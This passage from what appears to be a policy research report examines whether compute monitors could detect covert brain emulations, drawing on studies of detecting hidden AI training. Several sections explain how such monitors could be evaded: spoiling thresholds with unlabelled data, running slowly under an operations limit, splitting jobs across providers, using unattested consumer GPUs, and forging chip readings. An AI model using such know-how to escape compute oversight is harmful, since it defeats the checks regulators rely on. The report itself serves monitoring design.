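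Some mistakes in the reference stopped the check from detecting training and raised no alarms to alert the monitor. Kimpson recommends testing the check regularly with known examples of forbidden work. For emulations, ordinary neural simulations could serve as the test cases.

This approach is similar to asking, as Peisert does, whether a supercomputer job matches the work the user applied to do. It makes most sense at research centres and at facilities under an inspection agreement, where operators have to describe their work in advance. Ordinary cloud customers don't have to do this, and they change their software too often for a provider to record it all.

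Power readings are also a poor guide to how much hidden computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this on NVIDIA's A100 GPU in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and where the data is stored, so the same power reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, an inspector using the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity for the declared type of calculation. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The amount that couldn't be ruled out fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector run the declared work again. Without such access, an inspector couldn't convert unexplained electricity use into a reliable estimate of the number of neurons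 simulated or the hours of biological time.

### When the monitor trusts neither chip nor host

Readings from the chip are useless if the owner can fake them. Monfared and colleagues instead explored having the monitor give the GPU tasks and measure how long the answers take. If another program is using the chip, the answers should arrive late.

One of their tests is particularly relevant to brain emulation because it checks whether memory is free. The monitor fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that uses all of it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another program, the calculation takes longer. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network.

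A large emulation has to keep its synapses in memory for as long as it runs, so it would compete with the monitor's data for space. The test could therefore help check a claim that chips are idle. It would be much less practical on chips in normal use, because honest customers would also lose the memory that the monitor's data fills.

Other tasks stress different parts of the chip. Language models slowed down both tasks that used the matrix circuits and tasks that used the general-purpose circuits. A spiking network would probably interfere more with tasks that depend on memory than with matrix multiplication, which might give the monitor a rough idea of what kind of program was running. Monfared and colleagues tested only language models as the competing work and reported no detection or false-positive rates, so their methods can show that a chip is busy but not yet that it is simulating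 a brain.

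## Setting the alarm and checking it

A detector for neural simulations would be fairly easy to build from existing parts, but it is harder to find out whether it works well enough to use. Almost none of the jobs it examines will be neural simulations, so even a small error rate will produce many false alarms.

### Collecting examples

The developers would first need recordings of jobs whose contents they already know. For positive examples, they could run NEST, NEURON, Arbor, GeNN and a spiking network written in PyTorch. These runs should cover different kinds of model, including one based on a scanned fly brain, and range in size from one chip to hundreds of machines. The negative examples should include plenty of ordinary AI and scientific work, as well as the programs that most resemble neural simulations, such as graph analytics, sparse matrix solvers and particle codes.

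The MIT collection is a good model because Tang and colleagues released baseline classifiers with their labelled recordings, so other teams can compare methods on the same data. Vogelsang and colleagues have already designed much of what is needed to produce the positive examples. Their automated pipeline runs neural simulation benchmarks on different supercomputers from a shared configuration, then stores the results with a record of the settings. They want it to catch changes that slow a simulator down, but a centre could add power and network readings and get labelled examples with little extra work. The record of settings is important because researchers who used the pipeline's predecessor sometimes got significantly different results from supposedly identical specifications.

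### A fair test

A test can easily make a detector look better than it is. In *Supervised Classification of Cloud Workload Behavior Using Out-of-Band Performance Metrics*, Van Devender, Le and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four benchmark programs, each run five times on two cloud systems. They averaged the readings over each minute and trained a random forest on a random 60 per cent of the minutes. It was over 98 per cent accurate on the remaining minutes from the same recordings.

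On one of the two systems, the most informative reading was a process's start time. It is the same for every minute of a run, so a classifier could learn that whatever started at 2.15 on Tuesday was the sorting program, which would not help it identify a new run. Van Devender and colleagues classed the start time as "not useful", but they included it in the 98 per cent result.

At a minimum, all the readings from one run should go into either the training data or the test data, not both. For neural simulations, the developers should also hold out one simulator at a time, then one chip model at a time. The most realistic test holds out both together, because a monitor can't control which simulator a stranger uses or which chip it runs on. Unfamiliar chips may be a smaller problem than unfamiliar simulators. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their detector of AI training on a single model of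 data-centre chip, it was still over 90 per cent accurate on the other data-centre chips. Nobody has tried the equivalent test with simulators.

The detector also needs an "unknown" label. A classifier trained on only four other kinds of program will assign a weather model to one of them. Adding a separate check of how unusual each job is would be safer than relying on low category scores, because classifiers sometimes give high scores to kinds of program they weren't trained on. Kimpson used an isolation forest for this check. It splits the data at random until each recording is separated from the rest, and unusual recordings need fewer splits. A human-scale run on new software like CerebroSim might well be labelled "unknown", so a monitor should probably have someone look at very large unknown jobs and ignore the small ones.

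Results should be broken down by the size of the run. If a test includes 900 simulations on single chips and 100 on many machines, and the detector finds 95 per cent of the small ones but only 40 per cent of the large ones, the overall detection rate is 89.5 per cent even though the detector misses most of the large runs.

### Where to put the threshold

Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for covert training might set a low threshold and accept extra false alarms to miss less, while a cloud provider would rather not bother its customers with false alarms. Either way, the developers should set the threshold using recordings they did not use to train the detector.

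The recordings used to set the threshold have to contain only permitted workloads. Kimpson set a threshold that 5 per cent of permitted recordings would exceed, then added 18 recordings of AI training to the 340 permitted ones. This raised the threshold, and the detector missed the best-hidden training run completely, with no increase in false alarms.

The same mistake would be easy to make with emulations. If a monitor wanted a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and set the threshold from a million unlabelled jobs, about ten overlooked neural simulations could be enough to spoil the threshold. The regular tests that Kimpson recommends would have to include difficult simulations, because the spoiled detector still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training and would have passed an easy test.

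### Ten emulations in a million jobs

Suppose a monitor checks a million jobs a day, and ten of them are brain emulations. A million jobs a day is realistic, though the number of emulations is invented. Dorros (2026), in *OSPool Boasts 48% Growth in Users*, reports that a pool of computers shared by American universities completed 421 million jobs in twelve months, or about 1.15 million a day.

Suppose also that the detector is as good as Rahman and Tajdari's detector of AI training, which had a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. Those rates are for 30-second windows rather than whole jobs, so they are only a rough guide.

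- Emulations flagged: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 9.9
- Other jobs flagged: 999,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,600

Only about one alarm in 3,100 would be correct. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would require more than 600 people working full time.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all jobs that are emulations), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be right, f has to fall to about one in 100,000, roughly 3,000 times lower than in the example. Improving the detection rate hardly matters by comparison, since even perfect detection would find only about one more emulation every ten days.

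Showing that a detector was this good would also take a lot of data. If a test produces no false alarms in n independent tries, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The developers would therefore need to test about 300,000 ordinary jobs without a false alarm. Kimpson's detector raised none in 0.475 hours of permitted chatbot work, but that is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. Rahman and Tajdari had 26,496 windows, but these overlapped and came from only 1,396 runs, which included fewer than 20 different non-AI programs.

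A large computing centre could supply enough jobs to check a detector's false alarm rate. LRZ's *SuperMUC-NG Usage Report* (2026) counts 1,028,476 jobs in 2025 on one supercomputer near Munich. The centre could run a detector silently for a year and investigate every alarm. If the detector wrongly flagged one job in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms.

### Ignoring small jobs

The simplest way to cut false alarms is to check only large jobs. On SuperMUC-NG, jobs using at least 100,000 processor cores took 2.7 per cent of the computing time in 2025, or about 64 million core-hours (a core-hour is one core running for one hour). If these jobs lasted an hour on average, there were at most about 640 of them. A false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent would then produce at most about 20 false alarms a year.

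Suppose that in the illustrative example only 1,000 of the million daily jobs are large, and all ten emulations are among them. The monitor would get about 30 false alarms a day, and one alarm in four would be right. This assumes the detector makes mistakes equally often on large and small jobs, which might be optimistic if the largest jobs include many physics programs with message traffic similar to that of emulations.

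A size threshold only makes sense for someone looking for human emulations.

### Watching for longer

A monitor can also wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of windows and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag two in a row only 0.09 per cent of the time. Waiting for four in a row, which takes two minutes, would then nearly eliminate false alarms.

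The mistakes won't be independent, because a graph program that looks like a neural simulation now will probably still look like one in two minutes. The last column below assumes that 1 per cent of jobs are lookalikes that the detector flags every time, and that it flags the rest at random, just often enough to keep the overall rate at 3.06 per cent.

| Windows that must all look suspicious | Emulations found, out of 10 | False alarms a day if mistakes are independent | False alarms a day with persistent lookalikes |
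|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 30,600 | 30,600 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 940 | 10,400 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 29 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 1 | 10,000 |

Requiring repeated detections before raising an alarm filters out random mistakes, but not workloads that consistently resemble the one being sought. In Kimpson's experiment, the detector wrongly flagged 5 of 850 windows in which a chatbot was writing answers, and each was the first window of its run. The alarm required three suspicious windows out of five, so a single odd window at the start couldn't set it off. But undeclared non-AI programs set off the alarm almost constantly, and waiting longer would not have stopped it.

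Kimpson and colleagues faced the same problem in their simulated data centres, where recordings from one run share a rhythm and background. Their method of multiplying evidence scores limits false alarms to about one run in 1,000, however long the monitor watches. A million jobs a day could still produce up to 1,000 false alarms a day. A monitor could aim for one in 100,000 by raising the alarm only when the product of the scores passes 100,000 instead of 1,000. If every recording scored 5, this would take eight five-minute recordings instead of five.

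The limit holds only if the ordinary recordings used for comparison resemble the jobs the monitor will see. A graph program missing from those recordings could score highly every time it is recorded, and its product would keep growing as an emulation's would.

Detection also improves more slowly as observation continues. The method detected 44 per cent of the best-hidden training runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day.

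Mistakes can also be linked across jobs. The university pool's 730 users ran an average of about 577,000 jobs each. Many of these jobs were presumably the same program with different inputs, so one researcher could set off thousands of false alarms in a day. A monitor should group alarms by user and program, because a single enquiry might then clear them all.

### Combining different readings

A second test helps most when its errors have different causes from the first test's. Suppose a test based on chip readings wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of jobs, and a test for the rhythm of spike exchanges wrongly flags 1 per cent. If the errors are unrelated, requiring both flags leaves about 306 false alarms per million jobs. But some jobs, such as a graph program, might trigger both tests. If the second test also flags 30 per cent of the jobs that the first wrongly flags, about 9,200 false alarms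 per million remain.

The developers therefore need to measure how the second test performs on the first test's mistakes. Its overall false-positive rate isn't enough.

Two power meters would probably make many of the same errors. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's own power readings with those from a smart plug and found a correlation of about 0.9 for ordinary workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining their cable probe with chip readings, which is a sensible precaution against faked readings. But to separate simulations from lookalikes, a monitor would do better to combine power readings with something less closely related, such as network traffic, the names of installed programs or a large file read at the start of the job.

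Requiring every test to agree would miss any emulation that runs on one chip, because it sends no spikes across the network and would always fail the network test. It would be better to add up the evidence from whichever tests apply to a job of that size.

### Innocent users

Even a detector that never mistook another program for a neural simulation would flag many innocent people, because neuroscientists routinely run neural simulations. The exact number of simulations is hard to determine, but usage of one American service indicates the scale. The Neuroscience Gateway, which gives researchers free time on supercomputers, had over 1,600 registered users by 2024, according to *Towards building a trustworthy pipeline integrating Neuroscience Gateway and Open Science Chain*. Its tools include the neural simulators NEURON and NEST. A grant abstract published by NIH (2022), the US medical research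 agency, lists the gateway's yearly allocation as over 14 million core-hours.

The national programme that allocates this time, ACCESS (2026), logged 9.7 billion processor hours between September 2022 and June 2026, or about 2.6 billion a year. The Gateway's share would be roughly half a per cent. Some of that isn't simulation, because researchers also use the Gateway to process brain scans and electrical recordings, as Neuroscience Gateway's *Overview of the NSG Portal* explains. But groups that need a lot of time can apply for their own, which the Gateway's figure leaves out.

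European figures are even less informative. LRZ sorts its computing time by research field but has no category for neuroscience. Biology used 0.5 per cent in 2025, down from 5.3 per cent in 2021, and medicine used almost none.

If half a per cent of the million daily jobs were neural simulations, a perfect detector of neural simulations would flag all 5,000 of them along with the ten emulations, and only about one alarm in 500 would be right. The half a per cent is a share of computing time, so the true number of jobs could be quite different. Better telemetry wouldn't fix this, because an ordinary simulation and an emulation can leave the same trace.

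Ignoring small jobs would not spare all of these researchers either. *CoreNEURON* mentions individual projects with allocations of millions of core-hours.

People who model epilepsy and other brain diseases are especially exposed to false alarms. *Neuroscience Gateway enabling large scale modeling, AI/ML, data processing, and software dissemination* (Majumdar and Sivagnanam, 2025) announces a talk on detailed models of brain circuits, each with about 15,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. Researchers use these models to study epilepsy, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, and hope to build "digital twins" of individual patients' brains. An investigator who found a patient's name next to the words "brain digital twin" might easily think the alarm was right. The files might also contain medical records that the researchers can't legally show the investigator.

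Engineers who build spiking networks for AI could also set off the alarm, and they may have no connection with neuroscience to explain it. Their networks can be large. Majumdar and Sivagnanam also describe a platform of reprogrammable chips with room for 160 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, more synapses than the simulated mouse cortex had.

A monitor would do better to let recognised neuroscience groups register a project once than to exempt them altogether. It could then leave them alone unless the job changes substantially. An exemption would remove many false alarms, but the first mammal emulation will very likely come from such a group.

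### After an alarm

An alarm should start an enquiry. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which may have an innocent explanation but gives inspectors a reason to look further. The enquiry should begin with steps that hardly affect the customer, and most cases should end there.

1. Compare the job with its declared purpose. A research centre can read the customer's application for computing time without contacting anyone. If the application describes simulations of spiking networks, the alarm is explained, although the centre still doesn't know where the wiring came from. A cloud provider may have only a name and a payment record. Ansari points to a 2023 US executive order that imposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. Identity checks can show who is responsible for a job, but not what it does.

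2. Ask the customer. A few questions would settle most honest cases: which simulator is running, how many neurons and synapses the model has, where the wiring came from, and whether the network learns. The monitor can check some of the answers against telemetry. A customer who claims to be running the cortical microcircuit should need about 7.5 gigabytes for its 300 million synapses, at 25 bytes each. If the job is using 650 gigabytes, the explanation is incomplete at best. If the numbers do fit, the customer could still be lying about the source of the wiring.

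3. Request documents. Useful ones include the model's configuration files, the origin of its data, any ethics approval and published papers. With a configuration as complete as those Vogelsang and colleagues recommend, the monitor could rerun the model and compare the two traces. A good match would show that the documents describe a job of the right kind and size. It would not prove that the customer's network had the same wiring.

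4. Inspect the job with the customer's consent. An inspector could look at the connections in memory and trace them back to a brain scan or to a program that generated them at random. This is the only step that can show directly whether the job copies a particular brain. It would still leave open whether the emulation was faithful or could suffer. To protect patients and unpublished research, an independent specialist could examine the files and tell the monitor only whether the wiring came from a scanned brain.

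Some customers will refuse an inspection. They might be hiding an emulation, or they might be protecting medical records or a commercial secret, and a refusal alone does little to show which.

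## What disguise would cost and what would remain visible

Nobody appears to have tested a disguised neural simulation. The overhead measured for disguised AI training is a poor guide to it, because a neural simulation has no weight updates to hide. The closest evidence comes from engineers who rearranged their simulators for speed and measured the difference. Their results suggest which traces can change with little overhead, and simple arithmetic shows which ones can't shrink much.

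### Cheap changes

Software names are easy to change, but writing and maintaining a new simulator is harder. Senk and colleagues found it hard to run versions of NEST only a few years old on recent hardware, so someone with a private simulator would have to keep updating it or do without new chips.

Memory layout already varies a good deal. Schöfmann and colleagues store each synapse in 7 bytes: 4 for its strength, 1 for its delay and 2 for its target. Golosio and colleagues' simulator needed up to 25 bytes per synapse in total. Schöfmann and colleagues could also halve the space for the strengths without disrupting the network's statistics, but this didn't make the simulation faster.

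Ordinary software upgrades also change message patterns. Vogelsang and colleagues explain that older versions of NEST sent all their spikes in one round. A later version capped the size of each message to save memory, so sending the spikes from a busy moment could take several rounds. Developers have since removed the cap.

Feng and colleagues measured how some of these choices affect speed. They wrote a test program that reproduces CerebroSim's messages and tried several routes for passing them between processes. The best routes were 10 to 94 per cent faster than the alternatives. Using the standard MPI library instead of their own code made the program 19 to 35 per cent slower. So an operator could change where messages go and how they get there, but would lose between a little and about half of the speed.

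### What can't shrink much

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that disguise can only add to a job. For example, padding AI training with fake activity doesn't reduce the computation or bandwidth that the training needs. They support this with reasoning rather than experiments, and it seems right for total computation and total bandwidth.

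For a copied brain, which can't regenerate its wiring from a seed, the most useful total is the size of that wiring. Suppose a human brain has 100 trillion connections, or about 1,160 for each of its 86 billion neurons. If the targets were random, the shortest possible list of them would take roughly this much space per connection:

log₂(86 billion ÷ 1,160) + 1.44 ≈ 27.6 bits, or 3.5 bytes

With one more byte for each connection's strength, the whole brain would need about 450 terabytes. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a more compact format could reduce this, but the program would need time to unpack it.

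An operator willing to run the emulation more slowly could keep the wiring on disk. The program would then have to read a neuron's connections from disk whenever the neuron fired. At three spikes per neuron per second, it would read about 1.35 petabytes for each simulated second, and the evidence would appear in the storage system's records instead of the memory readings.

Total energy use also has a minimum, but the monitor can estimate it only if it knows the hardware, because the energy used per synaptic event has fallen so much since 2018. Message traffic has a minimum too, because each spike must be sent at least once to every machine that holds one of its targets.

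These floors help a monitor rule out jobs that are too small to be a human emulation, but they don't help much with recognising an emulation, because padding can hide a job's rhythm without reducing any total.

### Running slowly

An emulation's speed has no such minimum, and this is the biggest difference between emulation and AI training. Seferis and Fist assume that a company wants to finish training a leading model within about 18 months. They count monitoring as a success if it forces the company to take three years or more, because competitors will have moved on by then. They would therefore set an alarm threshold in operations per second, low enough that training such a model below it would take at least three or four years.

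Their example of a regulated training run uses 10²⁶ operations. Spread over three years, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is also Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for emulating a human spiking network in real time. At half speed, that emulation would fall under the limit. A mouse emulation, at around 10¹⁴ operations per second, would run at one ten-thousandth of the limit even at full speed.

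An unfinished training run produces a poor model, but an emulation has no end point it has to reach. Each simulated second is complete in itself, however long it takes to compute. An emulated person also wouldn't go out of date in three years, at least not in the way an AI model does.

Slowing the simulation still costs money. The microcircuit takes 0.67 seconds to simulate one biological second on one of the servers in Senk and colleagues' review. Kurth and colleagues measured that server's power draw at about 200 watts when idle and 530 watts with all its cores simulating. If an operator slowed the run tenfold by leaving the server idle most of the time, average power would fall to about 233 watts, but the energy used per biological second would rise from 355 joules to about 1,560. On rented machines, the same simulated time would cost ten times as much, unless the operator could manage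 with fewer or cheaper machines. The operator would also still have to store the model's wiring.

A slow emulation is also much less useful for work or conversation. If it runs 100 times slower than a living brain, a ten-minute chat takes almost 17 hours. But a scientist who only wanted to watch one minute of remembering would wait less than two hours.

Long runs also give a monitor more readings to combine, though that doesn't always help, and give technicians more chances to ask what a machine is doing.

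Running an emulation slowly makes it harder to find, but also limits how much it could suffer in the meantime. An emulation running 100 times slower than a biological brain would have less than four days of experience in a year.

### Work split between providers

A customer might also divide a job among several accounts or cloud companies so that no piece looks large. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Their method for AI training works roughly like this:

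1. Each provider checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the traffic between its machines. If any of the three exceeds a threshold, the job counts as possible training.
2. For each customer, the monitor adds up possible training jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector takes a look.

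The threshold for a single job has to be well below the legal limit, or a workload split into smaller jobs would escape detection. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in their example.

The method depends on providers knowing their customers and sharing records. As Rahman and Tajdari point out, it also depends on each provider recognising the pieces of a training run that it hosts. If tenants can disguise training as another workload, providers can't identify the pieces they need to add up.

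Seferis and Fist think split training would be detectable mainly because the sites have to exchange data. In experiments with small language models, researchers cut this traffic about 500-fold by having the sites share updates less often. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be easy to spot at the scale of a leading model, partly because it would come at regular intervals. They concede that their method fails if the sites can train with almost no communication.

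One form of that failure already exists for emulations of small brains, because separate copies don't need to exchange anything and each copy is a whole emulation. Spreading a thousand fly emulations over ten providers would hide how many there were.

Adding up jobs that ran in sequence wouldn't help much either, because no total number of operations makes a simulation an emulation. For large brains, the monitor could instead look for the transfer of data between providers. Moving even 450 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take ten hours.

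Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers could host the training of a leading model. That might hold for human emulations, but a mouse emulation needs only a handful of GPUs, which far more companies can rent out.

### Could one brain run in two places?

Splitting a single emulation is much harder, because its halves would have to exchange spikes at least once every minimum delay. This sets a limit on speed:

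real-time factor ≥ time for a message to arrive ÷ shortest delay across the split

Suppose a message takes 10 milliseconds and the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, as in the cortical microcircuit. Simulating one biological second then requires 10,000 exchanges of at least 10 milliseconds each, which take at least 100 seconds in total. The table gives the limit for other cases. The message times for LineShine and for the two sites in Japan are measurements, and the one for different continents is a round-number guess.

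| Connection | Message time | Limit with a 0.1 ms delay | Limit with a 1 ms delay | Limit with a 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop inside LineShine | 0.00107 ms | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| Two sites in Japan | 10 ms | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Different continents | 50 ms | 500 | 50 | 5 |

Distance alone therefore doesn't prevent an emulation from being split across sites, but a split emulation can run fast only if every connection across the split has a long delay. Signals between distant brain regions can take tens of milliseconds, but the connection with the shortest delay limits the emulation's speed, and in Feng and colleagues' human-scale run that delay was a single time step.

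The Japanese figure comes from a simulation that ran in several places. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* (Kuniyoshi, Kuriyama and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mouse that pushed and pulled a lever. Most of its brain ran on the Fugaku supercomputer, its cerebellum on a local GPU cluster and its body on an ordinary computer. The programs synchronised every 100 milliseconds of simulated time, so a 10-millisecond wait did little harm.

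They could synchronise so rarely because the sites exchanged only average firing rates, muscle lengths and a number that adjusted the strength of the movement, not individual spikes. This is a sensible way to attach a brain to a body, so a monitor shouldn't expect to find the two in the same data centre. Splitting the cortex between sites in the same way would lose the timing of individual spikes, and the result might no longer count as a copy of the brain.

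The rollback method that Feng, Zeng and colleagues tested on a supercomputer would let the two halves run ahead and correct their mistakes later, but it probably wouldn't work over the internet. In the microcircuit, a neuron has about 3,900 inputs, each firing around three times a second. If only 1 per cent of those inputs came from the other site, about 70 per cent of neurons would receive at least one spike from there in any 10 milliseconds. At real-time speed, the program would constantly be recalculating most of the network.

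If a human brain emulation were split between two sites, the traffic between them would be hard to miss. Suppose one neuron in ten sends spikes to the other site, and each spike takes 8 bytes. At 100 times slower than real time, the sites would continuously exchange about 2 gigabytes per second. Under the same assumptions, a mouse brain, with some 70 million neurons, would need only about 1.7 megabytes per second, roughly what a household uses to stream a film. But a mouse brain fits on one large server, so there would be little reason to split it.

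### Buying the hardware

All of this assumes that the emulation runs in a cloud, but a small one doesn't need to. When the cortical microcircuit first appeared in 2014, a second of its activity took several minutes to compute. By 2023 it ran faster than real time on a single gaming card, the RTX 4090. The microcircuit has more synapses than the fly models built from brain scans, though it isn't itself a copy of a brain. Anyone with a good gaming computer can run a brain emulation of that size at home, where no cloud provider will see it.

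An eight-GPU server should hold a private emulation of a whole mouse brain, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. Such a server is expensive, but a university department or a small company can own one. The simulated mouse cortex alone, with simple neurons and 7 to 25 bytes per synapse, would fit on one to four B200s, the biggest chips in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each.

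A rack of 72 such chips could hold about 550 billion synapses at 25 bytes each, about twenty times as many as the mouse cortex has. It would also draw over 100 kilowatts, which requires special wiring and cooling. Detection probably starts to become harder to escape at around this size. Beyond one rack, the operator needs a small data centre, and suppliers, landlords and the electricity company all have some idea that it exists.

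On present hardware, a human brain emulation would be too large to run unnoticed. The wiring alone would fill between 3,600 and 13,000 of these chips, which at about a kilowatt each would draw 4 to 13 megawatts before cooling. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human emulation with more detailed neurons to need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 GPUs. An operator willing to run the emulation slowly could use cheaper memory, but would still need about 625 servers with 4 terabytes each. A large company or a government could own all this openly without saying what it was for.

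Human emulations will fit on fewer racks as memory improves. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan twenty years later. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold, while memory grew only 540-fold, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. If the memory in a rack grew at that pace, one rack could hold a human brain's wiring in 16 or 17 years. This projection is crude, but it suggests that monitoring based on the size of a human emulation will work only for a limited time.

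### Readings that an owner can't forge

Rahman and Tajdari set out three things that the hardware would have to guarantee before a monitor could trust an owner's readings.

- The monitoring program must get its readings from a protected part of the chip. Otherwise the owner's software can hand it invented numbers.
- The chip must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware, and include a fresh number chosen by the monitor. The signature prevents substitution on the way, and the fresh number stops the owner from replaying last week's readings from an innocent job.
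- The monitoring program itself must prove that nobody has altered it. An owner could otherwise swap in a version that approves everything.

None of this is specific to AI training, so the same design could carry readings for an emulation detector. But it proves only that the readings are genuine, and a program that imitates another workload can also produce genuine readings.

It also does nothing about chips that lack the protection, including every gaming card in use today. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for monitoring AI generally leave out consumer hardware. That makes sense for AI training, where the worrying projects need thousands of chips, but it would exempt the only emulations that anyone can run now.

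External meters avoid forged readings, provided the inspector installs and seals them. Rahman and Tajdari recommend combining measurements from chips, racks and whole facilities, since an operator would then have to defeat all of them at once.

Comparing a building's power draw with the usage its machines report would reveal only large discrepancies. In a 20-megawatt data centre, a meter accurate to half a per cent could be wrong by 100 kilowatts. An undeclared human emulation drawing several megawatts would stand out. A mouse emulation on one server might draw 10 kilowatts, a tenth of the possible error, so an inspector would have to find it by walking the aisles and counting machines.
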